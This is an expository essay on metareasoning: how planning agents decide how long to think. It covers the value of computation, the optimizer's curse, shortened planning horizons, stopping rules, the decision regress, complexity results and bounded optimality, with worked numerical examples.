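Suppose action A has an upper bound of 50 that fell by 4 in the last cycle, while action B has an upper bound of 52 that fell by 12. The agent would now choose A because its bound is lower. If the next falls are a fraction r of the last ones, the bounds will be 50 − 4r and 52 − 12r, so B will look better whenever r is above a quarter. Averaged over r from 0 to 1, the lower of the two bounds will be 45.75 and the bound on A alone will be 48, so another cycle should save 2.25. The agent should run another cycle if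 it costs less than that.

The comparison uses 48 rather than the current 50 because the bound on A would fall even if the agent still chose A. The agent would then know more about the same plan without having improved it. Lin's other version treats the falls in the two bounds as unrelated, which raises the estimated saving to about 2.7. An agent using this version tends to think too much, because in practice the bounds often fall together.

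When the agent moves while thinking, it averages these estimates over the positions it might reach. It looks only one cycle ahead but repeats the decision at every step. If it has no record of how the bounds changed at its current position, it thinks for one cycle to get one.

Lin tested the method on a 100 × 100 grid, where the agent moves 11 cells at a time and the wind pushes it 10. The goal is in the top right corner. The worlds differ in what happens while the agent thinks.

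| World | Effect of thinking | Cost of the starting policy | Cost of the best policy if thinking were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, several costs of thinking | The agent stays in place | 1,089 | 104 |
| Stochastic, several costs of acting | The agent stays in place | 767 | 68 |
| Traps | Ten times as costly at the start as elsewhere | 979 | 114 |
| DynamicNOP-1 | The wind moves the agent, mostly away from the goal | 251 | 66 |
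| DynamicNOP-2 | The same, but the wind along the top row blows towards the goal | 119 | 66 |

One baseline did all its thinking in a fixed number of cycles at the start, and a second chose to think with a fixed probability at every step. Lin tried each with several settings. A third baseline did its thinking only when it had no record of the bounds at its position, which is Lin's method without the estimate of the value of thinking. Each method made 1,000 journeys in each condition.

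In the Stochastic world, the version with linked bounds beat every baseline at every combination of costs, even though the baselines' best settings changed with the costs. In Traps, it planned as little as it could at the starting point, where costs were high, and planned more after moving away. Planning only at the start did very badly.

The exception was DynamicNOP-1, where the best policy was to think for one to three cycles and then go. Lin's agent did well on many journeys, but sometimes the wind carried it to a position it had no record of. It then had to think again, and while it did, the wind carried it further. It did much better in DynamicNOP-2, where it could recover along the top row after drifting off course. When a mistake about how long to think is hard to undo, a fixed limit on thinking may be safer than a flexible rule.

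Lin's agent did badly when it forecast several cycles ahead, even though looking further ahead ought to help, as with the knight and the pawn, where neither step of analysis was worthwhile alone. Errors built up from one forecast to the next. They came from the agent's model of its own planner, since its model of the grid was exact.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

If an agent's model of its surroundings is inexact, some plans will look better than they are, and a search for the best-looking plan tends to find them. Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the model's estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. A single estimate averages 0, which is correct. The higher of two estimates is +1 three quarters of the time, so it averages 0.5. The highest of ten is −1 only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so it averages about 0.998, even though the plan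 the agent picks is still worth 0.

Here the agent gets less than it expected, but its choice does no harm because all the plans are equally good. It does lose if it also has a familiar option that it knows is worth 0.5. If it examines one doubtful plan, it will prefer that plan to the familiar option half the time and lose 0.25 on average. If it examines ten, it will almost always find one that looks better, and its average loss will be nearly 0.5.

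Searching an inexact model can still help. Suppose the real values of plans vary as much as the errors do, and both follow normal distributions. Then about half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real. A longer search finds a better plan, although it also widens the gap between the plan's apparent and real value. An agent that knows this can halve the apparent advantage before comparing the plan with a familiar option.

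The harm comes when the model's estimates for a few plans have very large errors. Suppose 999 plans in 1,000 are worth between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely, and the model estimates them correctly. The remaining plan relies on a mistake in the model, such as a wall that the agent can walk through only in the model. Its estimated value is 100, but its real value is −10. The agent draws plans at random and takes the one with the highest estimate.

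| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 66.9 | −2.6 |

As the agent compares more plans, the real value of the one it chooses rises at first, because it finds better ordinary plans. The real value then falls as the agent becomes likely to find the plan whose estimated value is too high because of the model's mistake. The estimated value of the chosen plan rises throughout, so the agent can't detect the fall from the estimate.

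### Shorter horizons for poorer models

One way to limit the harm is to plan less far ahead, because errors build up along a plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets ten steps in a row right 60% of the time and twenty only 36%. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives a subtler reason for agents that estimate their model from data to plan less far ahead.

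These agents discount future rewards by a factor of γ per step, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value. The effective horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the horizon the agent plans with from the one that determines its score. If the model is exact, the only possible benefit of planning with a shorter horizon is less computation, and the plan may be worse.

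A longer planning horizon gives an inexact model more influence over the agent's choice. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0 takes whatever brings the largest immediate reward, so errors about where its actions lead cannot mislead it. As γ grows, more policies could be best, depending on what the model predicts. With 10 states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. If the agent knows the rewards, and some states offer less than others, at least 256 of those policies could be best when γ is close enough to 1. An agent that chooses among many policies using little data is likely to overfit, picking a policy that fits chance patterns in the data.

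Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the agent loses compared with the best policy. In terms of the effective horizon, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ (Hₑ − H)R + 2H²R√(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

Here Hₑ is the horizon that determines the score, R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be best at horizon H, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The part before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as H grows. The rest is the loss from relying on an inexact model, which grows at least as fast as the square of H. An agent that doubles its horizon therefore needs at least 16 times as much data to keep the second loss from growing.

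The formula explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is too loose to use for choosing one. For 10 states, two actions, 10,000 trials of each action and 95% confidence, its lowest value is above 90, while the most the agent could lose is 100.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. They scored its plans with a discount factor of 0.99, which is an effective horizon of 100 steps. The best factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. In these problems each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so its effects probably fade within a few steps and looking far ahead helps little. A maze where one wrong turn matters for the rest of the journey would favour a longer horizon. Jiang, Singh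 and Tewari confirm in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that, for exact models, the loss from a short horizon depends on such features of the problem.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent with an exact model that it could not search completely. The agent used UCT, which samples possible futures, to plan in a standard test problem where a robot collects rocks. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate search depth always scored best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. Drawing too few samples from an exact model misleads the agent in much the same way as an inexact model does, so uncertainty from limited computation can also be a reason to look less far ahead.

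To choose a horizon, the agent can hold back part of its data, build a model from the rest, plan with several horizons, and check which plan does best in a second model built from the held-back part. This method came close to the best fixed horizon at every amount of data tested. The horizon can also vary by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error its model accumulates around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where the error is larger. This agent learned a good policy with less experience than agents that used a model without this adjustment or no model at all.

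### When a better predicted plan does worse

A shorter horizon limits how far ahead the agent plans, but the agent can still search too hard within it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, measured this in simulated robots that plan with learned models. Each model turns a camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. The robot scores a plan by the distance between the predicted final list and the list for an image of the goal, and smaller distances are better.

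In the main experiments, the planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those. It can repeat this up to 30 times before the robot acts. The stopping rule ends the search when the average predicted cost of the 30 best sequences improves by less than 1% two rounds in a row. The table compares this rule with the best fixed number of rounds, which Zhang and colleagues picked after seeing the results. The Wall task used a different learned model and different planner settings from the other tasks.

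| Task | Success with the best fixed number of rounds | Success with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 90.0% (30 rounds) | 88.0% (22.0 on average) |
| PushT (pushing an object) | 88.4% (30 rounds) | 87.2% (28.3) |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 72.0% (30 rounds) | 74.7% (22.3) |
| Cube (handling a cube) | 67.3% (10 rounds) | 63.3% (28.1) |
| Wall (navigation) | 57.6% (11 rounds) | 36.4% (29.0) |

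On TwoRoom, PushT and Reacher, the success rate levels off as planning continues, so stopping early saves computation and barely affects success. On Wall, the success rate peaks after 11 rounds and falls to 35.6% after 30, while the predicted cost keeps falling. The stopping rule ends planning only when the predicted cost levels off, so it runs nearly to the limit and misses the peak. The drop of 22 percentage points, measured over 250 attempts at each number of rounds, is too large to attribute to chance, although choosing the peak in hindsight exaggerates it a little. The evidence from Cube is weaker, with 150 attempts and a gap of four points.

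Zhang and colleagues also prove that no rule based on predicted cost alone can be safe in every case. They construct pairs of problems in which the predicted cost falls identically. For example, success in one problem might be highest between rounds 10 and 19 and drop at round 20, while in the other the plan might start to work only at round 20. A rule that uses only this cost stops at the same round in both, so it does worse than it could in at least one. Early-stopping methods for language models have a similar limit when they rely on the model's confidence.

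The planner might do better by checking how much several randomly varied predictions for the same plan disagree. Zhang and colleagues tried stopping the search when predictions for the best plans disagreed too much. On Cube, the strictest version raised success from 67.0% to 68.7%, below the comparison's peak of 71.3%. A slightly looser version stopped too soon on PushT, cutting success from more than 90% to 69.3%. Averaging five predictions for each plan helped more on Wall, raising success after 30 rounds from 35.6% to 50.8%, but it required more computation per round. Varied predictions from one model can also share the same error.

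### Trying an action instead of calculating

An agent can calculate what its model implies, but to find out whether the model is true, it usually has to act and see what happens. The value of a trial action, like that of a computation, is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus what the agent gives up to carry it out.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 30 points or a shortcut over a ramp, worth 80 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The shortcut works only if the robot can make a series of turns and its model is right about the ramp's grip. There is a 50% chance that the robot can make the turns, and a long calculation would settle whether it can. A short test drive would settle whether the model is right about the grip. The table gives the value of doing only the calculation or only the test drive, before deducting anything for the time it takes.

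| Chance that the model is right about grip | Value of the calculation | Value of the test drive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 |

A robot that trusts its model should calculate. At 30% confidence, the calculation is worthless, because even if the turns are possible, the shortcut is worth only 0.3 × 80, or 24 points, and the robot will take the safe route anyway. If a test drive shows that the grip is good, calculating becomes worth 15 points. The robot should therefore test first and calculate only if the test succeeds. Including the chance to calculate afterwards, the test is worth 7.5 points, minus any points the robot loses by calculating when it does so.

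A trial is worth more than further calculation when resolving doubt about the model could change the agent's choice, and when the trial's downside is small compared with that of acting on a false model. That downside can be large. For example, a robot that tests a ramp by driving at full speed may not be able to take the safe route afterwards. With calculation, the agent can discard a bad plan without suffering its consequences.

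Zhang and colleagues tested how well learning from real observations can make up for missing training data. They removed all training data from one corner of the TwoRoom world and set goals inside it. The robot succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% when they had removed the same amount of data at random. Updating the model with observations made during the attempts raised success to 56.0%, which recovered a little over a third of the loss. Part of this gain may have had little to do with correct predictions, since updates with the observed outcomes shuffled also raised success, to 46.4%. Penalising plans with uncertain predictions did not reliably help, because reaching these goals required entering the region where the model's predictions were most uncertain.

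Seeking out uncertainty is useful only if the agent can learn from what it finds. When the model could not change, rewarding plans for having uncertain predictions lowered success on every task at the larger weights tested, by up to 78 points. More accurate predictions also do not guarantee better actions. In one experiment on Reacher, updating the model cut its prediction error from about 1.1 to 0.63, but success fell in some tests.

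An agent can sometimes find a fault in its model by calculation, if it already has the evidence. Jiang and colleagues' method of holding back data does this, and so would replaying old journeys to see whether the model predicts how they ended. But stored evidence can't reveal a change that came after the agent recorded it. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to find its way from home to food every day, while the food and the barriers may move overnight. Suppose each barrier has a 10% chance of moving on any night. The chance that a barrier hasn't moved since the agent saw it is then 90% after one night, but only 48% after a week. By that point, a short walk to look at one barrier may help the agent more than planning a perfect route around the barriers it remembers.

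## The cost of deciding how long to think

An agent that chooses between walking to look at a barrier and planning a route around it has to work out which is the better use of its time. Working that out takes time as well, so the agent could first consider whether it is worth doing. The argument that this never ends has four steps:

1. Calculation uses time or other resources, so whether to calculate is a decision.
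2. A rational agent makes every decision by working out which option is best.
3. Working out which option is best is itself a calculation.
4. Before any calculation, the agent therefore has to make another decision, which requires another calculation, and so on without end.

If the first three steps are right, the agent can never begin. Savage raised this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. In a passage that Icard quotes, Savage wrote that it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act the person must decide on. He suspected that trying to do this formally would lead to "fruitless and endless regression", though he had not explored the idea carefully.

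Hacking answered that the higher levels soon take too little time to matter. A programmer might spend ten minutes choosing between two methods that each take hours of computer time, and can reasonably ignore the ten minutes. Suppose a calculation takes ten hours and each level of deciding takes a tenth as long as the level below it. The total then never exceeds about 11.1 hours, however many levels there are. But if each level takes as long as the one below, the total grows without limit as levels are added. Icard objects that Hacking gives no way to tell when the higher levels are short enough to ignore. Even when they are, an agent that must complete every level before the one below it has no top level to start from.

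Icard responds by rejecting the second step. A driver speeding towards a fork in the road should pick a side at once, because there is no time to consider whether to think. Under any theory that accounts for the time and effort thinking takes, an agent should sometimes act without thinking at all, and stopping to consult the theory in those cases would already violate it. So an agent can't consult the theory before every decision. It can still do the right thing without having worked out that it was right, much as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people can act intelligently without first considering how to.

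### Lipman's infinite hierarchy

Economists face a version of the regress when they describe people with limited rationality. They often assume that a person who can't find the best action will instead use the best procedure for choosing one. This looks inconsistent, since finding the best procedure may be even harder than finding the best action. Assuming that the person uses the best procedure for choosing a procedure raises the same problem at the next level.

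Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, accepts the regress and continues it transfinitely, adding further levels after all the finite ones. He shows that the result, properly interpreted, is a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way it could refine its perceptions. Thinking longer is then one of the options in the model, so no further decision remains outside it. The agent must choose the option it perceives as best, so limited rationality can consistently be described as a kind of optimal choice.

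The conclusion depends on including every possible refinement and on judging options as the agent perceives them. A chess player who wrongly believes that more analysis of a sacrifice would be useless will stop, and in this model the player has chosen the best perceived option. Lipman answers the charge that such models contradict themselves, but he doesn't give the player a method for deciding when to stop. No real agent could work through infinitely many levels one at a time. The later *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) models limited rationality more directly, as a failure to know everything that follows logically from what one knows.

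### Searches whose end no program can predict

Some questions about a search have no general solution, even for an agent with unlimited computing resources. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

To see why, suppose such a program existed. Someone could use it to write a second program, D, that takes the code of any program and determines whether that program would halt when given its own code. D then runs forever if the other program would halt, and halts if the other program would run forever. Given its own code, D would halt if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible, so the general halting test can't exist.

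This limits what an agent can know about open-ended searches. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A general halting test would settle this and every other conjecture that a single counterexample could refute.

Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable matters less to an agent with a deadline. The agent can always find out whether a search will finish within an hour by running it for an hour, but that uses up the hour. The proof also doesn't prevent the agent from getting useful probabilities from logical induction or records of similar searches.

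Icard gives an example in which a forecaster must report whether there will be ice on the roads, and both outcomes are equally likely. Reporting ice earns 15 points if right and loses 20 if wrong, while reporting no ice earns 10 if right and loses 25 if wrong. The forecaster can use an exact calculation or random sampling, each of which uses 2.5 points. The exact calculation has a 60% chance of never finishing, but if it does finish, its forecast is right 90% of the time. Random sampling gives a forecast that is right 75% of the time. The forecaster can also give up 1 point to find out beforehand whether the exact calculation will finish.

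| Plan | Average result in points |
|---|---|
| Report ice at once | −2.5 |
| Try the exact calculation | −0.4 |
| Use random sampling | 1.25 |
| Check first, then calculate exactly if that will finish and sample if it won't | 2.35 |

These averages follow from Icard's payoffs and probabilities. Icard prints lower figures for the last two plans because of arithmetic slips, but the plan that begins with the check is best either way. Turing's proof doesn't rule out such a check, because the check only has to work for one kind of calculation. The forecaster also needs the 60% estimate to see that the check is worth running. If the exact calculation were almost certain to finish, starting it at once would be better.

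### Why the best use of thinking time is hard to find

An agent may know all the relevant probabilities and still find it too hard to work out how best to use its time. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for three problems that they expect most metareasoning systems to face in some form.

One problem is deciding which options to examine. In one example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig. It gets 1 point for not digging and nothing for digging without finding metal. It has five units of time for tests before it decides.

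| Site | Chance of metal | Points if found | Time for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold) | 1 in 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B (silver) | 1 in 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C (copper) | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. The three tests together would take seven units, so the robot has to leave one out. Its best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, only gold would be worth more, so the robot should test for gold next. If there isn't, it should test for copper. This plan earns 2.28 points on average, compared with 1.5 for digging at site B without testing. The same analysis applies if each test is a calculation about a site instead of a measurement.

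With three sites, one can compare all the plans. With many options, even deciding which one to examine first is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This holds even if each option has at most one test, each test has two possible results, and each option's value can only be −1, 0 or 1. Choosing tests is like packing a knapsack, because each test takes up some of the time and adds some chance of finding a good option, just as each item takes up room and adds value.

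A second problem is how to divide time among several tasks. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it would save by running its planning program on each city for any length of time. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4 units. The extra hour changes the plan because the program saves a lot on the third city only after a long run.

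This problem is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It remains NP-complete even if the graph of savings against time for each city is an unbroken line made of straight segments. The problem becomes easy if every extra minute on a city saves less than the minute before. But many programs need time to set up before they produce any improvement, and others improve again after a pause when they switch methods.

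The remaining problem is to find out what situation the agent is in. A robot comes to a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 points and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but choosing the wrong action destroys the robot, so it should walk away, for 0 points, unless it is certain. It has three tests:

- It can check whether it is indoors. Half of staircases are indoors, and holes and canyons never are.
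- It can drop something and listen for it to land. It always hears a sound from a staircase, hears one from a hole half the time, and never hears one from a canyon.
- It can check whether there is a way around the gap. There is one for half of staircases and half of holes, but never for a canyon.

A robot with time for one test should check whether it is indoors, which earns a third of a point on average. With time for two, it should first drop something and listen. If it hears a sound, it should check whether it is indoors, and otherwise it should look for a way around. This plan earns 5/12 of a point. As with the knight and the pawn, the best first step is worthless on its own, because dropping something always leaves two possibilities for what the gap is.

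Planning such tests is NP-hard even if the true situation determines the result of every test. If chance also affects the results, as it does here, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe some of those problems are harder than any NP-complete one. Planning the tests is like planning for a game in which the robot and chance take turns, because a good plan needs a next test for every result that chance might produce.

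Conitzer and Sandholm do not regard their results as an argument against metareasoning. The results apply to finding the exact best plan in the worst case, so they do not rule out methods that are usually fast or that find nearly the best plan, such as the learned rule of Callaway and colleagues.

### A crude rule for how much to think

A method of this kind that takes little computation also offers a way out of the regress, if its benefit outweighs the computation it uses. Icard tested one in a simulation. An agent had to make a decision that depended on some of five related variables, with payoffs between 0 and 100. It could draw samples, each a possible state of the world, from its model of the variables, and then choose the action that did best across the samples. The agent lost the same number of points for each sample within a run, but that number varied between runs and averaged 1.5.

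Seven of the agents always drew the same number of samples. An eighth looked at the cost first and used a simple rule:

| Cost of a sample | Samples drawn |
|---|---|
| Above 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 9 |
| Below 0.5 | 15 |

Icard also penalized this agent for using the rule by as much as for taking one extra sample, which is a large penalty for looking up a number in a table. Over 100,000 runs, the agent averaged 68.5 points. Agents that always took two or three samples, the best fixed numbers, averaged 67.4. Those that always took one averaged 65.6, and those that always took nine averaged 61.1. When Icard removed the penalty for using the rule, the first agent's average rose to 70.6.

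The costs in the simulation may have favoured the rule. Icard drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3. About 13% of costs drawn this way are negative, which means that each extra sample adds points. If the simulation kept these cases, the agent with the rule gained about 1.2 points more from them than the agent that always drew two samples, which is about as large as its whole lead. Without these cases, the free rule's lead of 3.2 points would shrink but not disappear, so adjusting the number of samples to their cost does seem to help. It is less certain that the rule was worth the full cost Icard assigned to it.

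If the result holds, an agent can gain by thinking about how much to think, even after accounting for the extra computation, and one level of such thinking can be enough. The result doesn't show how an agent would find such a rule. Icard set the thresholds by hand, and they would be wrong for problems with much larger or smaller payoffs. Icard cites a similar result for sorting, in which a rule that chose among three sorting methods by list length was faster than any one method alone, though that rule is also useless for any other task.

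Icard then sketches an agent that could reason at any number of levels. After each step of thought, it runs a quick check with two possible results, "think" or "act". If the result is "think", the agent can consider any question, including how best to think about the problem, and then the check runs again. The check works like a reflex. The agent never deliberates about whether to run it, which stops the regress. Icard expects such an agent to do well but did not test it.

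Sezener argues that when an agent already reasons well, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because the agent reaches the same answer after more computation. A moderate amount can still do better than either. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where many rough adjustments often work better than a few precise ones that each take much longer to calculate. This is an analogy, but Icard's figures illustrate how metareasoning could do worse than none. With no penalty for applying it, the rule gained 3.2 points over the best fixed number of samples. If applying a rule with the same benefit subtracted 4 points, the agent would do better to draw two samples every time.

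### Judging the whole program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what a theory of rationality evaluates. Good's type II rationality applies to a single decision. It requires the best possible sequence of computations for that decision, and finding this sequence may take longer than the decision allows. Russell and Subramanian instead evaluate the agent's whole program, including its rule for when to stop thinking, by how well it does over all the situations it may meet. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average. In symbols, the best program is

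l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l in L(M)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments the agent may face, with a probability for each. V is the average utility of the outcome when M runs the program. Thinking time needs no separate term, because a slow program acts late and V already includes the effects of acting late. For example, a chess program that always finds the best move but loses on time will score badly.

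At least one program always meets this standard, because only finitely many different programs can fit in a machine with limited memory. For a computer with eight megabytes, the number is 2^(2^26). The best program can include a crude stopping rule, and it does not have to compute a justification for that rule while it runs. Of Icard's eight agents, the one with the table is the best on the problems Icard set, whether or not it could justify its thresholds.

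Russell and Subramanian find the best program for some very simple machines. Suppose a machine has three ways to choose an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine loses a fixed amount for every second, it should always use the method with the highest value after subtracting the loss. If it has a known deadline, it should use the best method that finishes in time, such as the 5-second method when the deadline is six seconds.

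If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds, the 7-second method finishes in time only 30% of the time and earns 0.21 on average. The 5-second method earns 0.25, and so does a program that runs the 2-second method first and then the 5-second one. No program built from these methods does better. The designer works this out beforehand, so the machine only has to run the methods in the chosen order.

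For more complex agents, finding the exact best program is probably very difficult. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a program to need a faster machine. A program l has this property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above n₀

where n measures how complex the environment is, V* is the program's worst result in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. The program may do badly in simple environments. In complex ones, it must do at least as well on the faster machine as any rival does on the original. Another version compares average results instead of worst ones. Both tolerate a constant factor in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms by how fast their running times grow. A program that needs a machine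 a billion times as fast would still qualify, so the property is useful only when k is fairly small.

The weaker standard allows one program to serve many deadlines. The designer finds a good program for a deadline of one second, another for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and the machine runs them in order. Running all of them up to a given length takes less than twice as long as running the last one alone, and the last one may take up to twice as long as necessary. A machine four times as fast makes up for both delays.

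In the example with three methods, the combined program runs the 2-second method twice and then the 7-second method. On the faster machine, it has an action worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best program for the original machine takes two seconds to reach 0.2 and seven to reach 0.5. But the combined program can't always determine when to stop without either a signal when the deadline arrives or a target for how good its answer should be. The right target depends on how much is lost by waiting.

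### Whether an ideal search can guide an agent

The definition of bounded optimality describes the best program but doesn't give a way to find it. Trying all 2^(2^26) programs is infeasible. In 2018, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a general objection to ideals of this kind in a comment on "Embedded World-Models", part of *Embedded Agency*. The comment later became a separate post.

In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, nostalgebraist argues that many theories of ideal reasoning start with a set of practical strategies, which real agents could carry out. The ideal is to search the whole set for the strategy that does best on the evidence so far, and then follow it. But this search is usually not a practical strategy itself. For example, logical induction considers all traders that run in polynomial time, and the algorithm that combines them takes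 longer than polynomial time. A real agent can only carry out a practical strategy, and any searching it can do is already part of that strategy. The theory therefore describes only the advantage of a search that the agent can't perform.

According to nostalgebraist, it also doesn't help to say that a good strategy approximates the ideal. A strong chess player may choose much the same moves as someone who consulted every chess player in the world and gave the most weight to those with the best records. But the strong player isn't necessarily following a rough version of this procedure, and the resemblance doesn't explain why the player is strong.

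Bounded optimality escapes part of this objection, because the best program is by definition one that the machine can run. But the machine usually can't follow the instruction to find that program. Icard describes a similar problem with a maze. Someone entering it for the first time is able to walk straight to the goal, but telling them to take the best path doesn't help if they don't know which one it is. They could follow a rule such as always trying the leftmost path first and turning back at dead ends. Icard concludes that the theory has different uses for someone designing an agent, someone judging how well it reasoned, and the agent itself. For example, a judge can say afterwards that another path would have been better, even though the walker couldn't have known.

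One commenter replied to nostalgebraist with an example from game search. A perfect chess player would follow every line of play to the end and assume the best reply at each turn. No computer can do this, but the ideal seems to have led to a practical method that works quite well, which is to search a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate who is winning.

Nostalgebraist answered that one can usually describe the same ideal in several ways, and that cutting each of them short gives a different practical method. The ideal can't explain why some of these methods work better than others, since all of them are shortened versions of it. Infinite series for pi show the same thing. Both of these series approach pi exactly:

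4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + 4/9 − …

3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + 4/(6×7×8) − 4/(8×9×10) + …

Two series that both converge to pi can give different estimates when cut off after five terms, such as 3.340 and 3.140. Perfect play in chess can also be shortened in different ways. A program could examine only the first legal move in each position and follow it to the end of the game, but it would play terribly. Limiting the depth of the search works because a quick estimate of a chess position is often roughly right, which doesn't follow from the definition of perfect play.

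On this answer, the ideal still has some value, since the description of perfect play did suggest which methods to try. Nostalgebraist accepts that general theories can be useful in other ways and denies only that ideals of this type can explain why a practical method works well or badly. To explain why a stopping rule works well or badly, we need facts about the searches it will control, such as how their hazard rates change or how many resources each sample uses.

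Another commenter on *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* pointed out that some practical programs do search among strategies. Neural architecture search, for example, looks for good neural network designs by testing a small sample of the possible ones. On nostalgebraist's argument, such a program is one more practical strategy, and it does not come close to searching them all. But it can still be worth running if the agent will use the result often enough. Suppose an agent gives up 10,000 points to test several stopping rules, and the best of them gains 1.1 points per decision, the lead Icard reported. The agent recovers those points after about 9,100 decisions. An agent that faces a kind of problem only once can't recover them, so it has to rely on a rule that it or its designer found on other problems.
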